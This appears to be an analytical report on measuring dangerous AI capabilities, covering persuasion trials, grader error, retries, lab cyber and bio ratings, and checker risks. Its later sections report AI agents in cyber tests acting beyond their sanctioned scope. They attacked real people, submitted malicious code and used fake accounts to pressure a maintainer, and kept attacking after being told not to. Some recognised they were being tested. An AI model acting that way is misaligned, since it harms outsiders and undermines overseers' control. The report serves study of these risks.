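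This is a test of compliance, so the text contains most of the evidence the evaluator needs. On a sample of messages chosen to include difficult cases, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. It was much worse at judging how strong an attempt was. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at different intensities on a 100-level scale, the evaluator identified the right level about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

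APE exposed a gap in the safety training of some 2025 models. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused all 100 direct requests for help with the same harmful acts. A developer that tested only direct requests would have missed this gap.

Attempts matter partly because a model can make so many of them. A message that persuades only one reader in 10,000 would still persuade 1,000 people if it reached ten million. But APE doesn't provide the success rate needed for that calculation. A model that tries on every topic could be so bad at persuading people that it is less dangerous than one that usually declines.

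### Google DeepMind's trials with people

The most direct way to measure a success rate is to run a trial. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the largest, which tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated their support for a policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

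- The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- A second group talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but had instructions not to deceive.
- A third group talked to the AI after the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and could also commit some of their bonus pay, for example by donating it to a campaign group or investing it.

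The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation with the AI adds to the cards, which is less than the full effect of the persuasion. For each group, the table gives the share of people who changed sides, out of those who started on the opposite side, and the share who committed bonus money. The odds ratio is for the AI that was told to manipulate, relative to the cards.

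| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
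| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The AI nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides in their opinions on finance, but its effects on behaviour were smaller. It clearly increased financial commitments only in the finance studies. It raised the share who signed a policy petition from 34% to 40% when told to manipulate, but had no clear effect on requests for financial or health advice. A test that records only stated opinions, as several of the automated methods do, could easily overestimate what people would go on to do.

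Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was least effective in health, but this is true only relative to the cards. Of the people who talked to the manipulative AI about supplements, 55% changed sides, compared with 49% of those who talked to it about policy. The odds ratio for health is low because so many people changed sides after reading the cards alone. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. A ranking of domains by risk therefore depends partly on how persuasive the control material was.

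In finance, the AI's advantage may have come partly from helping people understand the choice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation let participants engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those that came from good arguments.

#### Did manipulative tactics work?

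The researchers also used an LLM judge to look for eight types of manipulative tactic in the policy conversations. The judge found at least one in 30.3% of the AI's responses when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates, 49% and 46%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Across the three domains, the manipulative version did significantly better than the other AI in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. So the instructions sometimes helped, but using more tactics didn't consistently lead to more success. Some types of tactic were associated with more belief change and others with less, and none had a significant association with behaviour. These associations are hard to interpret, because the AI may have used certain tactics when a person was already resisting.

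The count of tactics is also uncertain, because the judge was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled but only 57% accurate on a harder set that two other people had labelled.

#### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, the Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an opinion they already held but more likely to act. An automated judge that models only one typical reader would miss differences like these.

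The country comparisons pooled the control group with the two AI groups, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not whether the AI had a larger effect in one country than another.

### The limits on testing people

Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups, and told participants so afterwards in a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. They rightly argue that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so human trials are proxies too. Somebody who stakes a one-dollar bonus on a fund may be much more careful with their savings. The trials also measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so they can't show how long the changes lasted.

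*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". King also warns, more defensibly, that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company nevertheless uses these trials to test its models, and it has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. King writes that the company is still working out how to test ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

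Simulated people can't be harmed, but using them can change the result. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with an LLM, the AI told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses, about twice the rate with real people. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

Testing people without telling them would be more realistic, but they couldn't refuse to take part. Kowal and colleagues cite an undisclosed persuasion study on ChangeMyView that raised severe ethical concerns, even though it avoided the most dangerous topics.

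The outcomes of phishing and fraud are easier to count. An organisation that sends its own staff a mock phishing email can record who clicks. That result is as definite as a captured flag, but the test requires real people, and the result applies only to those employees on that day. Someone who clicks also hasn't necessarily lost anything, because the attacker may still need a password or a payment, and testers can't take people's money to find out whether the whole fraud would work.

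The closest automated equivalent among the nine methods is MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which the model plays a con artist and another LLM plays a target with an imaginary $100. In the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, two of the fifteen models refused nearly every round, and the models' ranking had almost no relation to their general ability. The program counts the dollars accurately, but the total measures how readily the target, GPT-4.1-mini, gives away imaginary money.

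## How does having or lacking a checker change estimates of uplift?

A grader's mistakes can make the effect of AI look smaller than it is, hide it, or suggest an effect that doesn't exist. A checker also affects the danger itself, because a person who can test a model's answers can discard the failures and try again. AI companies face both problems when they rate the danger of their models. They can point to working cyberattacks, but they have often restricted biological help because they couldn't rule out that it was dangerous.

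### What an imperfect grader does to a comparison

If *p* is the true share of people who succeed in one group of an uplift study, the share that a grader passes is:

observed pass rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the formula counts the working answers that the grader passes, and the second part counts the non-working answers that it passes by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

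Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity marks 1,000 answers from each group. Without AI, the grader passes 45 of the 50 answers that work and 95 of the 950 that don't, for a total of 140, or 14%. With AI, it passes 90 of the 100 that work and 90 of the 900 that don't, for a total of 180, or 18%. The measured risk ratio would be 1.29, compared with a true ratio of 2.0.

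The ratio shrinks because false passes add a similar amount to both groups. The gap in percentage points shrinks less, from 5 to 4. When a grader has the same error rates in both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.8 here. This factor, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

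The grader also makes both groups look more successful than they are. Lee and colleagues show that imperfect grading tends to overstate low success rates and understate high ones. This grader overstates rates below 50%, and novices attempting a hard procedure will usually be far below that. A study could therefore exaggerate how many people succeed with AI and understate how much the AI helped them.

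The table gives this example and three variations. Each pair of rates lists the group without AI first.

| Grader | True rates | Observed rates | True ratio | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitive and 90% specific for both groups | 5%, 10% | 14%, 18% | 2.0 | 1.29 |
| Specificity falls to 80% for the AI group | 5%, 5% | 14%, 23.5% | 1.0 | 1.68 |
| Specificity rises to 95% for the AI group | 5%, 10% | 14%, 13.5% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
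| 50% sensitive and 100% specific for both groups | 5%, 10% | 2.5%, 5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the second row, AI doesn't help anyone succeed, but it makes wrong answers look better, perhaps through fluent prose and precise figures. The grader passes twice as many wrong answers from the AI group, so the study reports 68% uplift when there is none. In the third row, AI doubles the success rate, but graders who are suspicious of AI-assisted work pass fewer of its wrong answers, so the study finds no uplift.

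The last row resembles an execution check, such as a captured flag. Such a check can miss half of the working attacks and still give the right ratio between the two groups, as long as it has no false passes and misses the same proportion in each group. This is a large advantage over judging attacks by reading them, which often produces false passes.

The laboratory trial's scoring of cloning plans had the opposite problem to an extreme degree. It passed 27 of the 31 unworkable plans, so a group with no workable plans would still have scored about 87%.

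### Correcting for the grader's errors

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 14% corrects to (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 5%, and 18% corrects to 10%. The correction recovers the true ratio of 2.0, but only because the error rates used are correct for both groups.

Applying the same 90% figures to the table's second row would give estimated true rates of 5% and 16.9%. This correction would raise the apparent ratio from 1.68 to 3.4, making a false result much worse.

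Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two LLM judges, which were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores using the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the true difference fell well outside the confidence intervals.

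Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but one of the resulting intervals ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more directly on the labelled answers, got the direction right and roughly tripled the size of the gap. Fiedler's case compares two models rather than people with and without AI, and he chose biology as an example of severe failure. It still shows that a judge's errors can depend heavily on who wrote the answers, which is what an uplift study varies.

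Researchers don't always check whether a model judge's error rates are the same for different kinds of text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured the model's errors on pairs that included AI-written reviews, then applied the same error rates to pairs written only by people. They called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

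#### Why the error rates need a trusted oracle

Measuring a grader's sensitivity and specificity requires some answers known to work and others known to fail. Fiedler had an answer key. For an exploit, testers can check the grader's verdict against whether the exploit captured the flag. To check a verdict on a dangerous biological procedure, someone would have to carry out the procedure.

Expert labels avoid the experiment but change what the study measures. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, which is reasonable when people can tell whether an answer is correct. But if experts only read a procedure, the corrected figure estimates how many answers they would pass. Any mistake the experts and the grader share stays in the result.

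Estimating a grader's specificity takes many labels, even when the labels are trustworthy. Suppose researchers check the 90% specific grader on 100 answers that they know don't work. It should pass about 10, but could easily pass 5 or 15 by chance. The same observed rate of 14% would then be corrected to 10.6% if the grader passed 5, or to −1.3% if it passed 15. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were negative on a film dataset where the specificity estimate used only three labels.

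A result of zero dangerous answers can be just as uninformative, because the model might be safe or the judge might be unable to recognise danger. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of a judge that missed about four in five of the failure patterns it was supposed to catch, concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

Researchers without a trusted oracle can still report how large an error would have to be to explain their result. In the second row of the table, a ten-point fall in specificity is enough to produce the whole effect. Readers can then guess whether a fall that large is plausible.

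### Trying again

So far, each person has submitted one answer. Someone with a model can ask for twenty. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each answer from a model has a 5% chance of working, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one that works. A user who can test every answer will find it if it exists, but a user who can't test them must choose blindly among twenty plausible answers, so their chance of success stays at 5%.

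Many people would be somewhere in between. Suppose a user has the 90% sensitive, 90% specific grader and accepts the first answer it passes.

| What the user can do with up to twenty attempts | Chance of ending up with a working answer |
|---|---|
| Test every answer reliably | 64% |
| Use the imperfect grader | 31% |
| Choose blind | 5% |

More attempts would barely help the user in the middle row. Only 32% of the answers this grader passes really work, so the user's chance of success can't rise above 32%. For a harder task, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the limit would be about 8%.

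*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar limit in programming, where weak tests sometimes pass faulty code. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks and were more likely to be false. When the researchers penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was low even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked the answers. The more attempts it took to get a pass, the more likely the pass was to be false.

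Without a checker, it can be hard to recognise a right answer among a model's many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers from a model for each problem in a set of mathematics problems. On many problems, the right answer appeared, but only rarely. An answer key would pick it out, while choosing the most common answer could easily miss it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that methods like choosing the most common answer stop improving well below the share of problems that the model solves at least once.

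#### Attempts are not independent

The 64% figure is calculated as if every attempt has the same 5% chance of success. Real tasks vary, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites evidence that a few have high success rates while many have very low ones. At the extreme, a model with a 5% average might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others. Giving it twenty attempts at each task would then leave its score at 5%.

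Actual results lie between these extremes. In ExploitGym, agents exploited 239 of the intended flaws across all runs, compared with 157 in the best single run, although the larger total also reflects different models and longer time limits. A forecast based on a single-attempt score should therefore be accompanied by results from some repeated runs.

### How many attempts should an evaluation count?

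An evaluation that allows only one attempt understates the risk from users who can reliably check whether an output works. If users can't check, counting the best of many attempts overstates the risk, because the testers picked out the best one with an answer key that users lack. The right number of attempts to allow depends on what users can test and how much each failure would set them back.

For exploits, it is usually fair to count a success if any of several attempts works, because an attacker with a copy of the software could also test several attempts in private. ExploitBench gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts runs code on the target.

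Attacks on a live network are different because a failed attempt might alert the defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from ten long attack scenarios that Irregular ran. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. An attacker who can rehearse should expect a success rate closer to 90%, while one who gets a single chance should expect one closer to 59%.

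In biology, users get some feedback on whether a protocol works. A beginner can see that cells have died, and Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts during their eight-week trial. But each attempt can take days, and a failure often doesn't reveal which step went wrong. The trial allowed a realistic number of attempts for people with a laboratory and two months. A test that takes the best of a hundred written protocols would assume that those people had a way to identify the best one, which they don't.

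AI can also provide uplift by letting an attacker make more attempts. Suppose it doesn't improve the quality of an exploit, but allows twenty attempts in the time that previously allowed two. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 64%. A study that compared single attempts would still report no uplift. This example fits the UK cyber agency's description of recent AI-assisted attacks, in which AI changed the speed and scale more than the methods.

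When both groups already make many attempts, the ratio can be misleading in the other direction. If AI doubles the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64% without AI and 88% with it. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.4, while the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 24. The gap is more useful for estimating the number of successful attacks.

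### Cyber ratings and working attacks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links safeguards to capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical". A wrong rating can therefore delay research or leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

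GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating began as a precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

After 25 days of uncertainty, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. The model had a perfect ExploitBench score, but OpenAI didn't fully trust the score because on one task the model had failed to exploit the intended flaw and then succeeded by recalling a different known one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

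OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas of their own. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts could find out whether the first attack would work on the real product by running it, while someone who had only read it might have argued about the answer.

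The rating still required some judgement, because OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular's tests found serious new flaws in real products but produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, criticises much of OpenAI's safety case but accepts this rating. That seems right, since an evaluator would need strong reasons to treat working attacks on two major products as exceptions.

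### Biological ratings and doubt

Precautions came earlier in biology and have lasted longer. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that coming models would reach High and described safeguards to have ready. OpenAI then applied these safeguards to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution. More than a year later, the system card for GPT-6 Astra still said the model should be "precautionarily treated as High".

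The rating rests mainly on four question sets, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded the expert threshold on three. OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. One of those two, the tacit-knowledge set, exceeded its threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct:

| Question set | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
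| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit-knowledge set has only 60 questions. The model answered 38 correctly, and the adjustment added 16, which moved its score from well below the threshold to well above it. Counting refusals this way can make a model look more capable because its safety training has improved. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to that training, and Mowshowitz also thinks they are probably artefacts.

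OpenAI has tried to make its tests for Critical biological risk less dependent on scoring by software. It is retiring the test in which other models scored DNA designs, because a better score might mean only that GPT-6 Astra had learned to reproduce those models' mistakes. The four current tests compare predictions with laboratory measurements, and GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all of them. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, for example, its best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.

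These scores are much easier to trust than the thresholds. OpenAI says it is difficult to decide what score should cause concern, and it set the three new thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. A checker can measure how accurately a model predicts an experiment's results, but not how accurate the model must be to help somebody build a weapon.

The same division between cyber and biology persists in the newest models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. But the division isn't strict, since OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 as High in both areas in July 2026. This suggests that cyber ratings are also partly precautionary until test results are conclusive.

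#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has made similar choices. According to gentic.news, it activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of its threshold for novel ones. It added protections against both.

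Anthropic had some direct evidence for the 2025 decision. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's trials with novices found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter rating. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with about eight to ten people each. With five people in each group, a single false pass changes that group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

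Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should prompt action before a model reaches one, which leaves a margin for measurement error. Its threshold is still exploratory for harmful manipulation, where the company has to rely on human trials.

### The case for precaution, and the objection

The argument for acting without proof is about the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to matter, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* their cost to everyone else. The safeguards are worthwhile if:

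*q* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is a hundred times *C*, any *q* above 1% is enough. Evaluators can't measure *q* for biological weapons, but few would confidently put it below 1% for a model that is better at troubleshooting than most virologists.

Requiring proof that a harmful output works before applying safeguards would also favour release, because the safeguards would never start if nobody could safely test the output. The article on gentic.news argues that the lack of good measurements creates a bias towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would shift the balance towards caution.

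The safeguards also have a reasonable chance of working. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI's finding that successful misuse would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. A company that monitors its users would have many opportunities to notice it.

The objection is that every model will meet the standard of "cannot rule out". Without an oracle, a low score might mean that the model held back or that the test was poor, and a high score counts against the model. The best available physical evidence also only weakly supports the precaution, because Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit on their main measure, although they tested only models from 2025.

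Precaution has downsides that are easy to overlook because nobody demonstrates them either. OpenAI expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to create more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. Biological safeguards can also obstruct medical research. If *C* is larger than companies assume, the inequality can reverse.

Ratings also become less informative when a label such as "High" can mean either that someone demonstrated the danger or that they failed to rule it out. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability rather than a distinct step up, so the model's unchanged rating is consistent with the evidence. But the rating would probably have stayed the same if the model had become somewhat better or worse.

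On balance, the case for precaution is strong when safeguards impose little burden and are easy to relax, such as monitoring or extra checks on a narrow set of requests. It weakens as restrictions spread to ordinary research and uncertainty persists from one model to the next. Companies could answer much of the objection by stating in advance what result would lead them to relax a safeguard. The standard would have to be strict. If a doubling of novices' success were unacceptable, even the laboratory trial's results wouldn't have been enough to clear the 2025 models, because the interval for the risk ratio extended to 2.62.

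## What are the risks of building such checkers, and what is done instead?

Evaluators want reliable checkers to measure danger, but an attacker could use the same checker to pick out the harmful outputs that work, and a developer could use it to train a model to produce more of them. The added risk depends on whether attackers can already run the check themselves, which they usually can in computer security but mostly can't in biology.

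### Sorting good answers from bad

A reliable checker would let someone without expertise discard a model's bad answers and keep trying, which can greatly raise their chance of success even if the model does not improve.

The laboratory trial gives this argument some indirect support. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many AI users had cloning plans that couldn't have worked, and a checker might have warned them.

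A checker for software exploits may add little risk, because attackers can already install a copy of a program and run an exploit against it. Wang and colleagues built the ExploitGym benchmark from flaws in existing collections of bug reports, and each flaw already has a patch. The benchmark would still save an attacker some work, though only on these patched flaws, because the researchers rebuilt old versions of the software and confirmed that each flaw could be triggered. Only 185 of their 403 candidate browser flaws made it into the final set.

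The reply is much weaker for biology, where the only decisive check is laboratory work. A program that could replace that work would remove an obstacle for attackers, though they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. An inaccurate program would help them much less, but a biological checker accurate enough to be useful to evaluators would also be useful to attackers.

### Training a model against the check

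In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A checker can supply those scores. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to three kinds of harmful output.

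| Wei's condition | Exploit, tested on a copy of the software | Biological procedure, tested in a laboratory | Persuasive message, tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, once testers choose the effect | Mostly | No, because readers differ |
| Checking takes seconds | Often, once the attack has run | No, it can take days or weeks | No, somebody has to read and respond |
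| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes, on separate copies | Only with more staff and equipment | Only with more participants |
| The result closely follows the answer's quality | Mostly | Less closely, because poor handling can ruin a sound procedure | Loosely, because reactions vary |
| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | Usually not, because a flag gives only pass or fail | Sometimes, by measuring the product | Yes, on an opinion scale |

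Exploits meet most of the conditions. The last condition matters less than it seems because, as Wei points out, developers can average pass-or-fail results over many attempts. Laboratory procedures are too slow and too hard to run in large numbers. Replacing human readers with simulated ones would make persuasion fast and cheap to check, but the results would be a poor guide to whether a text persuades real people.

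Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that models had so far solved them. Another example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions to mathematical and engineering problems by repeatedly guessing and checking.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, since Wei says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Wei also offers no measure of verifiability for testing whether the relationship is proportional. The post's prediction that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify is hard to disprove, because any unsolved task might be impossible.

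Verification alone isn't enough to train a model. If the model never passes a check, a pass-or-fail score gives it nothing to learn from. OpenAI's models never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, even though checking a flag is trivial. But the concern about dangerous checkers depends only on the weaker claim that a better check makes training easier, which is hard to dispute.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or software tests. For a dangerous task, this preparation would amount to building a checker, which could then speed up the growth of the ability it was supposed to measure.

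Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a similar warning from biologists about training models on data that links a virus's genetics to traits such as how easily it spreads. A checker could use those data to score a model's answers. An inaccurate checker is less useful for training because it also rewards answers that it wrongly scores highly. This may have happened when the 2022 drug-discovery program searched for molecules with high predicted toxicity.

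Withholding a checker would do little to stop a large AI company, which could build its own test environments for exploits. It would also make no difference to people who can use a model only through a chat window, since they can't train it. A released checker would matter most to people who can train a downloadable model but couldn't build the checker themselves. That group may be small in software, where checkers are fairly easy to build, but in biology it could include almost everyone who can train a model.

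### Test sets that teach what they test

A published test set can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it memorized the answers. If the subject is dangerous, the answers could also teach people how to cause harm. Publishing only the questions reduces both problems, though a detailed question can still reveal part of the answer.

Wang and colleagues see one advantage in the fact that some ExploitGym tasks have no working exploit, because a model is less likely to have memorised a solution that isn't widely available. Some of the Linux flaws had published exploits. For those tasks, the researchers cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the flaw, and removed details of the attack from the description.

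The missing solutions also make the benchmark less accurate, because nobody can tell which of the unsolved tasks are impossible. But a complete set of solutions would be a collection of several hundred working exploits.

### Tests that reach real people

In July 2026, AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare two of its cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

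In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but several attempts failed only because people were alert.

AISI had allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

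The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

#### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how much that belief mattered (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They replayed the situation with a program that imitated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

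Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work so they can continue without the full record. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm somebody. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions.

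The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be too high for a test connected to the internet.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although human developers use those assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where the models themselves said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

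These findings matter for checkers because testers who rely only on a captured flag could count a run that harmed an outsider as an ordinary success.

#### Accidental connections

AISI's case was unusual because AISI had chosen to allow internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

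Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic later found the fourth incident among those tests. It dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Execution checks are safe only if someone has isolated the test environment properly. A defender of these checks could fairly blame all this harm on poor isolation rather than on the checks themselves.

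### The case for building checkers

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues write that AI-written exploits can help both defenders and attackers. Defenders can use them to learn which flaws are severe, decide what to repair first and test whether their protections work. Attackers can use the same ability to cut costs and reach more targets, and less skilled people can attempt attacks that used to be beyond them. The researchers don't claim to resolve this conflict, but they argue that deciding on safeguards will take a wider discussion, which needs measurements like theirs.

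With the standard defences on, GPT-5.5 repeated only 3 of its 27 browser exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its 38. Defenders can learn from these totals that protections which stop one model may not stop another. The totals are much less useful to attackers, because they don't show how to get past the defences.

Without measurements, evaluators can become complacent. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The incident showed that the risk had changed, and AISI admits that it didn't revisit its judgement quickly enough as models improved.

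A lack of measurement can also cause alarm that nobody can confirm or dispel. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They may be right, but the survey measures only what experts believe, and the best physical trial so far was too small to provide much evidence about people who finish the whole process.

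For software, the benefits of building checkers seem to outweigh the risks, because attackers can already test their exploits and defenders badly need to know which reports are real. The opposite is probably true in biology. An accurate checker for dangerous procedures would give attackers a way to test them that they can't easily get now, and developers have been able to adopt safeguards without one.

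### What evaluators do instead

#### Harmless stand-ins

Many evaluators replace the dangerous task with a safe one, such as producing a harmless virus or answering questions with known answers. After the July incident, AISI also built 100 simulated cyber scenarios to test whether models would attack people outside the assigned challenge. The models' actions in these scenarios cannot affect the real world.

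This makes the tests less realistic, and the problem may grow as models get better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it realised too often that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays they analysed, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested.

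They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when real people were involved. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation.

#### Restricted access to models and test sets

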